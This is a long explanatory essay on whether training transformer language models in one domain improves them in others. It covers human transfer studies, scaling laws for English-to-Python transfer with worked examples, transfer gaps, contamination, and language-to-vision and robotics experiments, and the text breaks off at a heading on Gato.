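# Transfer of Knowledge Across Domains in Transformer Language Models, and Whether It Could Arrive Within a Decade

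## What transfer between fields means and how it can be measured

Transfer is a change in performance in one domain (the target domain) that comes from training in another (the source domain). Psychologists have studied it in people for more than a century, and machine learning researchers borrowed the term from them. *Transfer of Learning* (Perkins and Salomon, 1992) gives the examples of a driver who learns to handle a truck sooner because of experience with a car, and a chess player whose sense of strategy might carry over to politics. Perkins and Salomon concede that no sharp line separates transfer from ordinary learning, because even a student who repeats a lesson the next day does so under slightly different conditions.

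Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text in nearly every field at once. Whether learning in one field makes them better in another, and whether it could do so dependably within about ten years, depends first on how they learn.

### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights, arranged in layers. Most leading models use a design called the transformer. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model turns each token into a list of numbers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention determines which earlier tokens matter most for the current one and mixes their information into it. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next, then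 adjusts the weights to make that token a little more likely.

A transformer language model uses one set of weights for every subject, so training it on a chemistry textbook can improve or worsen how it handles a tax return. This is the basic reason to expect any transfer between fields.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides training into stages, starting with pretraining, which takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. The model predicts text from a vast and varied collection and forms reusable internal patterns, called features, that nobody wrote in by hand. Knowledge transfers between fields at this stage when a feature formed on one kind of text also helps the model predict another.

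Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. It carries over whatever those examples share with other tasks, which may be a method of solution or only a style of answering. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model tries problems and earns a reward when an automatic check finds its answer correct, so the method suits mathematics and computer code. The model usually writes out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering, and the reward strengthens whatever reasoning led to correct results. If that reasoning consists of general habits, such as testing a special case, it might also improve a legal argument, but tricks for competition algebra would not.

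In in-context learning, a model picks up a task from a few worked examples in the prompt. Its weights don't change, and the learning lasts only as long as the examples stay in its context. An open question, raised by a commenter named Hastings on Numendil's early and openly speculative essay *Transformer language models are doing something more general* (2022), is whether learning from about five examples works only when the training data already contained the task.

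### Near, far and negative transfer

Near transfer is transfer between tasks that look alike, while far transfer is between tasks that share only a deeper structure. In *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, Sala and Gobet (2017) give moving from a Samsung phone to an iPhone as an example of near transfer and moving from Latin to mathematics as an example of far transfer. The distinction is useful but imprecise. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving rings between pegs, has the same logical rules as a puzzle in which three monsters pass crystal globes to one another. Perkins and Salomon could not decide whether transfer between the two was near or far. They report that people usually miss the connection but use it well once somebody points it out. *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), a review of a century of research, sorts transfer along nine dimensions and concludes that a single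 figure for "far transfer" is misguided.

One way to measure transfer, despite its loose definition, is to apply the same task to gradually less familiar material. Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, did this with letter puzzles of the form "a b is to a c as j k is to what?" They replaced the Latin alphabet first with the Greek one and then with a list of arbitrary symbols. Children and adults easily transferred the skill to both, but the language models of the time did not.

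Transfer can also do damage. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Negative Transfer*, adopt a definition that compares one learning procedure with itself. Let ε(S,T) be the error on the target domain after the procedure has used data from both source and target, and ε(∅,T) the error when it has used the target data alone. Negative transfer occurs when

ε(S,T) > ε(∅,T).

They connect this to a standard theoretical bound, ε_T ≤ ε_S + ½d + λ, where ε_T and ε_S are the errors of one trained model on the target and source domains, d measures how far the two domains diverge, and λ is a constant for the problem. Because this is an upper bound, a large divergence allows a high target error but does not imply one. When d is large, the bound can be high even if ε_S is close to zero, so excellent performance in the source domain guarantees little by itself about performance in the target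 domain.

### How well people do it

The experimental record begins with evidence against the idea that practice improves the mind in general. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, had five people practise marking every printed word that contained both *e* and *s*. They tested the same people before and after the practice on other letter pairs, on misspelled words and on picking out capital A's. Performance on the practised task improved a good deal, but the improvement carried over only partly to the other tasks. Accuracy rose most for two pairs that each share a letter with the practised pair, *s* with *p* and *e* with *r*.

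After about 250 minutes of practice marking English verbs, another of Thorndike and Woodworth's subjects needed 30 percent less time and made half as many errors. On other parts of speech, the same person saved less than two minutes out of nearly 43, and errors rose from 15 to 50. Thorndike and Woodworth called their experiments rough, and the numbers for any one person deserve little weight. But Thorndike's explanation has lasted. He held that practice on one task improves performance on another to the extent that the two contain identical elements.

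The experiments most directly relevant to connections between fields came much later. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, used a puzzle about a doctor who must destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour also kill the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays affect neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they add up only at the tumour. Some participants first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. A large force would set off mines on the roads to it, so the general splits the army into small groups that converge along different roads. The table gives the share of students who found the converging-rays solution, in whole or in part.

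| What the students had | Share who solved the problem |
|---|---|
| No story | 8% (4 of 50) |
| Story memorised along with two unrelated ones, no hint | 20% (3 of 15) |
| Story memorised alone, no hint | 41% (7 of 17) |
| The same 17 students, after a hint to use the story | 76% (13 of 17) |
| Story memorised along with two unrelated ones, with a hint | 92% (11 of 12) |

The hint left students to work out the analogy themselves. In the version with three stories, it was only that one of them might help. Students without a hint remembered the story about as well as those who got one, recalling on average 33.5 of its 43 statements against 32.1. They had the knowledge and could apply it, but most never noticed that it was relevant. Gick and Holyoak suspected that only one of the 15 had made the connection alone. These are small groups of undergraduates, so the exact percentages are uncertain,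 but the gap between 20 and 92 percent is too large to put down to chance.

People can notice that an earlier problem is relevant and still fail to apply it to a new one. Novick and Holyoak (1991) distinguish retrieving the earlier problem from mapping it onto the new one. In their experiments, students learned a method based on least common multiples from a problem about planting a garden, then faced problems about marching bands and packets of cookies that involved the same mathematics. Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, reports that only 50 to 68 percent succeeded even when told exactly which numbers corresponded.

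The evidence for broader claims of far transfer is weaker still. Sala and Gobet pooled studies of whether music lessons and memory training improve children's other abilities. Music lessons appeared to help by 0.25 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread) when the comparison children did nothing special, but by only 0.03 when those children did some other new activity. Memory training raised scores on other memory tasks by about 0.45 standard deviations, which is near transfer. In *Cognitive Training* (2022), Gobet and Sala drew on later analyses to put the overall effect of far transfer at zero.

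A course of lessons for children is a very small intervention compared with pretraining a language model, so these results are weak evidence about what models can do. They are better evidence about how to measure transfer, because much of the apparent far transfer disappeared when the comparison group also had an activity.

### Three meanings of transfer, and the evidence for each

Writers on AI use "transfer" for at least three different findings, and a model could show one without the others.

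*Needing less data* means that a model already trained in one field learns a new one from fewer examples. To test for this, researchers train two copies of a network on the same target data, one pretrained in the source domain and one starting from random weights. They measure the saving as effective data transferred, which is the extra target data that the copy trained from scratch would need to match the pretrained one. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Barnett, 2024) adds a second quantity, the transfer gap, which is the part of the remaining loss (prediction error) that no amount of pretraining in the source domain would remove. Both can be measured precisely, but neither involves a model recognizing any connection between ideas.

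*A skill that spreads* means that training on one kind of task raises scores on tasks outside that training. A before-and-after comparison is too weak to show this, for the same reason Sala and Gobet found in people. Almost any further training can teach a model to follow instructions more closely or write longer answers, and either may raise its score. A convincing study also trains a second copy of the model on unrelated material for the same length of time, and checks which abilities got worse.

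*An unprompted connection* means that a model working on a problem in one field brings in an idea from another without anyone suggesting it. To measure this, researchers should follow the hint experiments and pose the problem first without a hint, then again with the other field named. Comparing the results would show whether the model failed to notice the idea or failed to use it. Researchers would also need to know that nobody had already published the link. One success shows that such connections are possible, but estimating how often models make them requires counting the failures too, which developers have less reason to publish.

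### Why contamination spoils the tests

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close variants of them, in the training data. It may have affected the results when *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) tested GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, on the radiation problem. When asked, GPT-3 correctly matched the general to the doctor and the army to the rays. But psychologists had been discussing the puzzle and its fortress story in print for more than forty years, and GPT-3 may have learned the answer from the web text it was trained on. Explaining an analogy on request is also evidently a different ability from using it to solve a problem. On another problem, paired with a story about a genie moving jewels between bottles, GPT-3 listed the main correspondences but could not turn them into a workable solution.

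Removing exact copies of test questions from training data can leave reworded versions behind. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) finds many reworded test items in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had worked hard to filter out duplicates. In controlled experiments, training on such items raised accuracy on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, by up to 22 percentage points, while scores on a comparison test stayed flat. The paper recommends reporting a comparison test because a flat result there is a useful warning sign of contamination. But this check can miss contamination, since training on reworded items from one programming test also raised scores on a second, which looks like transfer if only the scores are examined.

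All three kinds of evidence are weaker if the training data already contains what the model appears to have transferred. A measured saving in data is inflated if the "source" text included material from the target field. Confirming that a task was untrained requires searching the training data, which most developers keep private. An apparently original connection may repeat a remark in an obscure paper. To reduce these problems, researchers can invent tasks, use text written after the training data ends, or train a model only on text from before a discovery. They can also use problems that nobody had solved, which is why the unit distance result, which used number theory to solve a geometry problem, attracts so much interest.

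### Why forecasters care, and what "reliably" could mean

RLVR needs an automatic check, and many fields have none. A program can test a proof or run code within seconds, but it may take years to learn whether a business strategy or a diagnosis was right. If transfer is strong, abilities that a model gains where answers can be checked will spread to fields where they cannot, and progress in mathematics will be an early sign of progress in many other fields. If transfer is weak, each field will need its own data, graders and training. Barnett argues that where little carries over from pretraining, the supply of good examples limits performance, so the transfer gap should help predict how hard a job is to automate. Barnett also calls firm conclusions premature because the available data are limited. Transfer matters more now than when Barnett wrote, because capability gains increasingly come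 from training after pretraining, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Kilov doubts that transfer matters so much for general intelligence, because human experts also transfer poorly. Radiologists are no better than other people at finding Waldo in a crowded picture, and neurologists do badly on heart cases. On this view, a system made of millions of narrow competences could count as generally intelligent even with few connections among them. This is a fair reply to anyone who makes analogy the test of intelligence. It matters less for a forecast, because a system built one field at a time would still need separate work for each field and probably would not find links between them.

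A prediction of "reliable" transfer can be checked only if it specifies a success rate over all attempts, the range of fields covered, and whether a person may point out the link. The range matters because success between algebra and geometry implies little about law and medicine. Between a fifth and two fifths of students solved the radiation problem without a hint when the useful story was fresh in memory. A model that did as well across many pairs of distant fields, with the useful idea somewhere in its training data, would be doing something harder than those students did, though few people would call a success rate of two in five reliable. "Within a decade", counted from late 2026, means by about 2036.

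## How much English text helps a model learn Python

Researchers can measure a saving in data more exactly than the other two kinds of transfer, and they do so with scaling laws. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a result such as a model's loss from the model's size and the amount of its training data. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) fitted one to the saving in data. Their target domain was the programming language Python, and their main source domain was English text. The two overlap because programmers write comments and name functions in English, but they are otherwise quite different.

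### Turning a lower loss into an amount of data

The OpenAI researchers trained transformers of many sizes in three ways. Some models started from random weights and trained only on Python. Others trained first on web pages, Wikipedia and books, and then on Python. The rest were pretrained on data that was half code in other programming languages, and then trained on Python. They varied the amount of Python between runs and trained every model until its loss on unseen Python stopped improving.

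The loss is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability that the model assigned to the token that actually came next. When Python was scarce, pretrained models reached a lower loss than models trained from scratch. A difference of a tenth of a unit means little to most people, though, so Hernandez and colleagues converted it into effective data transferred, D_T. If a pretrained model has seen D_F characters of Python, and a model of the same size would need D_E characters to match its loss from scratch, then

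D_T = D_E − D_F

In one case, a model with 40 million parameters was trained on 300,000 characters of Python after pretraining. It did as well as a model trained from scratch on roughly a thousand times as much Python.

Across the runs with little Python, one formula fitted well:

D_T = 1.9×10^4 · D_F^0.18 · N^0.38

D_T and D_F are measured in characters of Python. N is the number of parameters, excluding those that encode the vocabulary and token positions. The number 1.9×10^4 is a fitted constant.

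### A worked example

For a model with a billion parameters, N = 10^9 and N^0.38 is about 2,630. Multiplying by 1.9×10^4 gives 5.0×10^7, so the law becomes D_T ≈ 5.0×10^7 · D_F^0.18.

With a million characters of Python, D_F^0.18 is about 12, so D_T is about 600 million characters. With 100 million characters, D_F^0.18 is about 27.5 and D_T is about 1.4 billion. Adding the 100 million characters that the model was actually trained on brings the total to about 1.5 billion. The table compares these totals with those for models pretrained on half text and half other code, for which the fitted law is D_T = 2.1×10^5 · D_F^0.096 · N^0.38.

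| Python seen in fine-tuning | Worth, after English text | Worth, after half text and half other code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million characters | about 600 million | about 2.1 billion |
| 100 million characters | about 1.5 billion | about 3.3 billion |

Pretraining on English therefore has the same effect as making a small Python dataset 600 times larger, but it is equivalent to only a 15-fold increase for a dataset that starts out 100 times bigger. Using a hundred times more Python thus raises the total effective data only about two and a half times.

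Both examples have to fall within the range where the law holds. A billion parameters is near the top of the sizes tested, since Hernandez and colleagues describe GPT-3, with 175 billion, as two orders of magnitude larger than their models. They also restrict the law to a low-data range, where D_F is no more than a tenth of D(N), the data that a model of size N needs to reach 99 percent of the performance it would get from unlimited Python. A million characters is well within this limit for a model this large. A hundred million probably is too, because they illustrate the low-data range with runs on 300 million characters, but their estimate of D(N) is noisy.

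The results are approximate even inside the range. For the model with 40 million parameters, the fitted formula gives a D_T about 475 times D_F, while the researchers read a ratio of roughly 1,000 off the curves. The estimate of "about 600 million" could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

A more basic worry is that the English text already contained some Python. Without any fine-tuning, the larger models did about as well as if they had trained from scratch on an amount of Python equal to 0.3 percent of their text. Hernandez and colleagues tested whether stray Python explained this by mixing in that much more. If the text had already contained 0.3 percent Python, and the models had learned nothing useful from the rest, the effective amount should have doubled. It rose by a factor of 4.5, so each added character was worth about 3.5 characters of Python learned alone. If the stray Python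 was worth as much, it made up at most about 0.09 percent of the original text, so most of the benefit came from transfer.

### What the exponents may measure

Hernandez and colleagues interpret the exponent on D_F, which they call α, as a measure of how close the source domain is to the target, with a smaller α meaning they are closer. It was 0.18 for plain text and 0.096 for the mixture of text and other code, as one would expect if a model already trained on JavaScript gains less from each new page of Python. α from English to Python need not equal α from Python to English.

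The exponent on model size, β, was 0.38 for both kinds of pretraining. "Scaling Laws for Transfer" hypothesizes that β depends only on the model's architecture and the target domain, and that it measures how well the architecture generalizes there. The evidence is two source datasets and a single target, so the hypothesis is very tentative. For plain-text pretraining, β is about twice α, the exponent on the amount of fine-tuning data, so making the model ten times larger increases the effective data transferred about as much as fine-tuning on a hundred times more Python.

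Other programming languages helped a little less than the researchers had guessed before running the experiments. They expected that making half of the pretraining data code would increase the effective data more than tenfold when a model had seen only a few examples of Python. Under the fitted laws, the increase is about elevenfold after one character of Python and about sevenfold after 300 characters, and it keeps shrinking as the model sees more Python.

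They also extended the law to a model the size of GPT-3 that had seen a single character of Python, and estimated that its training on English was worth 370 million characters of Python. With 300 characters of examples, the estimate would be 2.8 times as large. They suggest this may be why large models learn from a few examples in a prompt, but the estimate extrapolates to five orders of magnitude less data than they tested, and it treats in-context learning as though it were fine-tuning.

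### When pretraining hurts

Because D_T is always positive, the formula can't describe cases where pretraining does harm. Outside the low-data range, with more than about 100 million characters of Python, the smallest models (a million parameters) did better when trained from scratch than after pretraining on text. Giving the pretrained models 10 or even 100 times D(N) didn't close the gap. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, meaning that the weights settle into a state suited to English and adapt poorly afterwards. They thought better tuning might fix it, and that large models might behave differently.

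Larger models can show something similar. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025), a study of 774 training runs across many human languages, compared two ways of making a 2-billion-parameter model good at one language. Fine-tuning a multilingual model was better at first, but training from scratch overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Few specialised fields have anything like that much text, so this kind of harm is not a practical concern for most of them.

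Too much pretraining can also make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, fine-tuned saved versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, to follow instructions. The version with 3 trillion tokens of pretraining did up to 3 percent worse on the instruction test than the one with 2.3 trillion, and about 2 percent worse on standard tests of reasoning and knowledge. Before fine-tuning, the longer-trained version had performed better.

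To find the cause, Springer and colleagues added random noise to the weights of much smaller models. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained longer, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. Longer pretraining improves a model but also makes it easier to disrupt, and past some point the disruption outweighs the improvement. They saw no such loss in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, so that point may come later for larger models.

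Pretraining can also hurt when the new task shares no structure with the pretraining data. *Directional Optimization Asymmetry in Transformers* (2025) reports that on an artificial task of learning arbitrary pairings, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, finished with a loss 1.41 above the best possible when it started from pretrained weights, compared with 0.91 above when it started from random weights.

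### The transfer gap

The Python law includes the size of the model but not the length of its pretraining. Barnett did the reverse. Using 15 saved versions of one model with 2.8 billion parameters, from early to late in its pretraining, Barnett fine-tuned each on small samples from five datasets. The 750 runs fitted a formula that Mikami and colleagues had proposed for image recognition:

L(p,f) = (A·p^−α + G)·f^−β + E

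L is the loss on the target dataset, p is the number of pretraining steps and f is the amount of fine-tuning data. E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect model would have because the data is partly unpredictable. A, α and β are fitted constants, and α and β here are not the exponents in the Python law. As pretraining continues, A·p^−α falls towards zero and leaves G, the transfer gap. After that, only more fine-tuning data can reduce the loss, by shrinking f^−β.

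| Target dataset | Transfer gap G (95% interval) | Irreducible loss E |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia of an invented universe | 2.57 (2.34 to 3.05) | 0.54 |
| Statistics textbook | 1.31 (0.95 to 1.98) | 1.37 |
| Emails from the company Enron | 0.60 (0.44 to 0.86) | 1.37 |
| Genome of a house cat | 0.55 (0.52 to 0.60) | 2.68 |
| Recent mathematics papers | 0.17 (0.00 to 0.17) | 1.76 |

The encyclopedia results show why a large gap is hard to overcome. At the model's last pretraining step (143,000), the fitted value of A·p^−α was only about 0.05, while G was 2.57. Pretraining forever on the same kind of data would therefore remove about 2 percent of their sum. More fine-tuning data would help, but with the fitted β of 0.123, halving the remaining excess loss takes about 280 times as much.

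G seems to reflect how much there is to learn in a dataset as well as how much of it pretraining supplies, so it is a poor measure of the distance between two fields. The cat genome has a smaller gap than the textbook, even though DNA has very little to do with English. Barnett attributes this to the genome's high irreducible loss, arguing that the model found little learnable structure in it, so there was little for pretraining to miss. The Enron emails have a larger gap than the mathematics papers, although the emails were in the pretraining data and the papers appeared after it was collected.

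The gap matters for forecasts of automation because, where G is large, cheap text can't replace examples from the field itself. Barnett suggests this could be the main obstacle in robotics. But the measurements come from one model and fine-tuning samples of 10 to 1,100 tokens, which is far too little evidence to rank occupations.

### Whether larger models transfer more

If G shrinks as models grow, transfer may start to work in fields where it now seems not to, even without much new data. Barnett thought this plausible but didn't vary model size. The positive exponent on N in the Python law also suggests that transfer improves as models grow.

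More recent support comes from Apple. Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, sorted a large collection of web text into 16 groups by meaning. They pretrained models on all of it and then specialised copies on single groups. Their scaling law includes an extra loss for models that have had little specialised training:

E_Δ = E_p · 1/(1 + (N/N_s)^γ_1) · 1/(1 + (D_k/D_s)^γ_2)

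N is again the model's size, D_k is the number of specialised tokens, and the other quantities are fitted constants. The extra loss shrinks as either N or D_k grows, so it behaves like a transfer gap that larger models can close. Seto and colleagues fitted the full law to models of up to 1.3 billion parameters and used it to predict the losses of models with 2.7 billion to within 0.012 on average. But they included the shrinking term because they expected the extra loss to shrink, and good predictions from the whole formula don't establish that this term is right. Their specialised groups were also parts of the pretraining data, so this is near transfer.

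A small set of experiments on two OpenAI models of the GPT-3 generation, Babbage and the much larger Davinci, seems to show the opposite. The experimenters used eight tasks, five mathematical and three multiple-choice. For each pair of tasks, they fine-tuned a model on 200 examples of one and then 10 of the other, and compared its score on the second task with that of a model fine-tuned on only those 10. Babbage generally gained more percentage points from training on the first task than Davinci did. The experimenters concluded that the ability to generalize may grow more slowly with scale than particular skills do.

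This is weak evidence that larger models transfer less. Davinci probably started with higher scores than Babbage on many of the tasks, and a model that starts at 90 percent can't gain more than 10 points. Larger models also tend to need fewer examples, so the 10 examples may already have taught Davinci most of what the other 200 could. Either effect would make the measured gain smaller even if Davinci had carried over more from its pretraining. A fairer test would convert each gain into effective data by finding how many examples of the second task alone produce the same score.

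The direction of transfer is the more believable finding. In both models, training on addition helped with subtraction much more than training on subtraction helped with addition. But fine-tuning on nearly anything raised scores on questions about faith, which suggests that some of the apparent transfer came from practice with the question format. Training the comparison model on something unrelated would have shown how much of the transfer came from this practice.

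### What has held up since 2021

Later studies support the central finding that transfer follows regular curves, so that small experiments can predict larger ones. They disagree with the early formulas about the shape of those curves. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, pretrained models on general web text and then trained them further on code or mathematics, as part of a study with more than 450 runs. The best fit was

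L = A · D_1^−α_1 · D_2^(−α_2 + α_3·log D_1) + E

where D_1 is the number of tokens in general pretraining, D_2 is the number in the new domain, and the remaining letters are positive constants. The term α_3·log D_1 is the new part. It means that a model with more pretraining starts from a lower loss in the new domain but improves more slowly with each additional token.

In Barnett's formula, the rate of improvement is the same however long the pretraining lasted. Liew and Kato tested that formula and found that its typical error was larger than the new formula's, both on code (0.0022 against 0.0016) and on mathematics (0.0033 against 0.0017). All of these errors are small, but the difference between the formulas matters over long extrapolations, where the new one implies that a heavily pretrained model will eventually fall behind a lightly pretrained one. Liew and Kato looked for that crossover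 in a related set-up, in which they enlarged a pretrained model and continued training it, but the results were too noisy to show whether it occurs.

The asymmetry of transfer has held up well. Longpre and colleagues estimated how much each of 38 human languages helps a model learn each of the others. Across all pairs, how much one language helped another was almost unrelated to how much the second helped the first (a correlation of −0.11), although closely related languages such as French and Spanish helped each other about equally. On a scale where zero means that adding a second language neither helps nor hurts, pairs with the same writing system averaged −0.23 and pairs with different ones −0.39. Interference was therefore common even between human languages, where one might expect transfer to be easy.

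They also generalized the idea of effective data. Their law adds up the training data in all languages, weighting each language by how much it helps the target. With separate weights for the most relevant languages, the law explained 82 percent of the variation in loss across mixtures it had not been fitted to, compared with 66 percent when all other languages shared one weight.

Python is an unusual target for transfer. In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models either on two passes through the same code in one programming language or on one pass each through two languages. For six of the seven languages, adding a second language was consistently better than repetition. Java gained most, with its loss falling from 0.903 under repetition to 0.718 when C#, which has a similar design, replaced the second pass. Python did slightly worse with every second language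 except Java, although adding Python helped the other languages. An exponent measured with Python as the target may therefore be a poor estimate even for other programming languages.

Engineers now use the same reasoning to plan training. In *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training*, Zhou, Diao and colleagues (2026) express transfer in compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. They measure a pretrained model's loss on new data, then calculate how much compute a model trained from scratch on that data would need to match it. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 6 trillion tokens of pretraining, this came to 7.0×10^20 operations, only a third of the compute they planned to use for training on another 55 billion tokens. That seems very low, given that 82 percent of the new data was general web text, and may result from fitting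 the curve to models of 100 and 500 million parameters. The method still chose good settings for the training run, but its figure is a doubtful measure of transfer.

*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) covers a case the Python experiments left out, in which developers mix specialised data into pretraining from the start. Its scaling law, fitted to runs with up to 5 percent specialised data, correctly predicted that a model trained with 10 percent would begin to overfit (memorise its training examples and get worse at handling new ones) after about 70 billion tokens. Similar laws fit other kinds of data, including photographs in *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) and medical scans in *Knowledge Transfer Scaling Laws for 3D Medical Imaging* (2026).

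### The law in a timeline estimate

Soon after the Python law appeared, people began using it in the debate about when AI might transform the economy. A draft report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra had estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI system capable of this. The estimate depended heavily on the task's horizon, which is how long a model must work before it gets feedback on how well it did. If feedback takes ten million times longer than in next-word prediction, each training example requires about ten million times as much compute.

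In a comment on the draft, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used the law to estimate how far transfer could reduce the compute needed to train on long tasks. If M is the compute needed to train on short tasks, training from scratch on 10^13 long examples would take 10^7·M. Shah suggested making the model c times larger, pretraining it on short tasks and fine-tuning it on far fewer long ones.

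A model c times larger needs about c^0.8 times as much pretraining data, and each example costs c times as much to process, so pretraining costs c^1.8·M. Transfer then has to supply nearly all of the 10^13 long examples. With a starting size of 3×10^14 parameters, the Python law gives

1.9×10^4 · D_F^0.18 · (3×10^14·c)^0.38 = 10^13

and therefore D_F ≈ 7.74×10^17 · c^−2.1. Each long example costs 10^7·M/10^13, so the total is

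M · (c^1.8 + 7.74×10^11 · c^−2.1).

This is smallest when c is about 1,163, where it equals 6×10^5·M. The multiplier has fallen from 10^7 to 6×10^5, a factor of about 16. Shah had already expected transfer to save a couple of orders of magnitude, so the result hardly changed Shah's timelines. In a later discussion, *how do scaling laws work for fine tuning*, Shah points out that the calculation includes pretraining.

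Shah called this a very rough calculation and said its weakest assumption was that constants measured on English and Python also apply to short and long tasks of any kind. The calculation arrives at a model with about 3.5×10^17 parameters, more than eight orders of magnitude larger than the models Hernandez and colleagues tested.

The total also leaves out that a model c times larger uses c times as much compute on every fine-tuning example, just as in pretraining. Including that factor changes c^−2.1 to c^−1.1. The minimum total is then more than 4×10^7·M, at a c of about 10,000, which is more compute than training from scratch takes. With the constants for pretraining on text and other code, the corrected total is about 4×10^6·M, two and a half times less than training from scratch. Whether transfer saves compute in this calculation therefore depends on how closely the short tasks resemble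 the long ones, which experiments on Python can't measure.

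## Language training carried over to images, games and robots

English and Python are both text, but researchers have also looked for transfer from language to data without words, such as photographs, proteins and robot arm movements. The same kind of network can process all of these because engineers can split almost any data into a sequence of tokens.

### A language model with its main layers frozen

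In *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) froze the attention layers of the language model GPT-2 and its feedforward layers, which process each token separately. These layers hold nearly all of the model's weights. The researchers trained only a new input layer, a new output layer, the numbers that mark each token's position, and some small scaling factors between layers. On a photograph task, the trained parts made up about 0.086 percent of the network. Because attention was frozen, the model had to rely on what GPT-2 had learned from text to combine information across a sequence.

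They tested the networks on seven tasks. Two used strings of bits, and the network had to recall a string when half of it was hidden or mark where two strings differed (XOR). The other five were evaluating nested list operations, reading handwritten digits, sorting small photographs into ten classes, sorting the same photographs presented one grey pixel at a time, and assigning a protein to one of 1,195 folds. The table gives the share of test items each network got right.

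| Task | Frozen, trained on language | Frozen, random weights | Fully trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit recall | 100% | 75.8% | 100% |
| Bit XOR | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| List operations | 38.4% | 34.3% | 38% |
| Handwritten digits | 98.0% | 91.7% | 99.1% |
| Photographs | 68.2% | 61.7% | 70.3% |
| Photographs, pixel by pixel | 38.6% | 36.1% | 42% |
| Protein folds | 12.7% | 9.3% | 9% |

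The last column is a weak comparison. Several of its scores come from other papers or from three-layer networks, which were used because the 12-layer version was hard to train on small datasets. The network with random weights is a fairer baseline because it is otherwise identical to the language-trained one. Language training raised the score over that baseline on every task except XOR. Both networks scored perfectly on XOR, but the language-trained one needed only about one-fortieth as many training steps.

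Some of this gain had little to do with language. Lu and colleagues also tested random weights with the same average and spread as GPT-2's in each layer, which keeps the typical size of the weights but discards everything else GPT-2 had learned. These weights recovered about three quarters of the gain on list operations and half of the gain on proteins, though they did worse than ordinary random weights on both photograph tasks. Training on bit recall instead of language gave almost the same score on digits (97.8 percent), and training on images gave better scores on photographs. Proteins provide the strongest evidence that language in particular helped, because networks trained on images or bits did worse on that task than random weights. Lu and colleagues suggest that a protein resembles a sentence, with discrete units and a kind of grammar.

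A more serious doubt concerns the comparison with full training. In *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021) pointed out that the original experiments used a single learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) for nearly every task, and that this rate was too high for training all of a network's weights. The code for the list task also cut problems off at 512 tokens and dropped the closing brackets, which made the longer problems impossible to solve. Rothermel and colleagues fixed the code and reran four of the tasks with a wide range of learning rates.

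| Task | Frozen, random | Frozen, language | All trained, random start | All trained, language start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List operations | 38.9% | 46.1% | 57.6% | 56.3% |
| Handwritten digits | 98.0% | 98.5% | 98.7% | 99.0% |
| Photographs | 61.8% | 66.3% | 77.8% | 77.7% |
| Photographs, pixel by pixel | 44.2% | 54.7% | 62.0% | 67.8% |

The frozen language model still beat a frozen model with random weights, but it did worse than full training on all four tasks. When all the weights were trained, starting from the language model made a large difference only on photographs fed in pixel by pixel. Language training therefore helps with images but does not replace training on them.

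### From Wikipedia to simulated robots

In offline reinforcement learning, a system learns from a fixed record of earlier attempts instead of making its own. The Decision Transformer writes this record as a sequence of the reward still to come, the current situation and the action taken. It then predicts the next action much as a language model predicts the next word.

Reid, Yamada and Gu (2022), in *Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, pretrained such a network on Wikipedia before teaching it to control three simulated robots. The average score rose from 74.7 to 78.3, on a scale where 0 is random movement and 100 is expert performance. Starting from GPT-2 instead gave 80.1. Training time on the walking robot fell from 3 hours 14 minutes to 43 minutes, with similar savings on the other two.

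The evidence for these gains has several weaknesses. Nearly half of the rise to 78.3 comes from one of the nine combinations of robot and dataset. The baseline scores come from the original Decision Transformer paper, while the pretrained networks also had an extra training objective that made their inputs more similar to the model's representations of words. The timings come from two different pieces of code. On four Atari games the pretrained networks scored higher on average, but on Breakout the difference (280 against 267.5) was much smaller than the variation between runs.

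A network with GPT-2's design, pretrained on images instead of text, scored only 3.7. This is strong negative transfer, and it counts against a popular reading of these experiments. Numendil speculated that well-trained transformers all end up in the same small region of possible weights, whatever their training task, and that most of training is spent getting there. The image network was trained on about as many tokens as GPT-2, so it should have been nearly as good a starting point if this were true.

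### Gato and the Atari games

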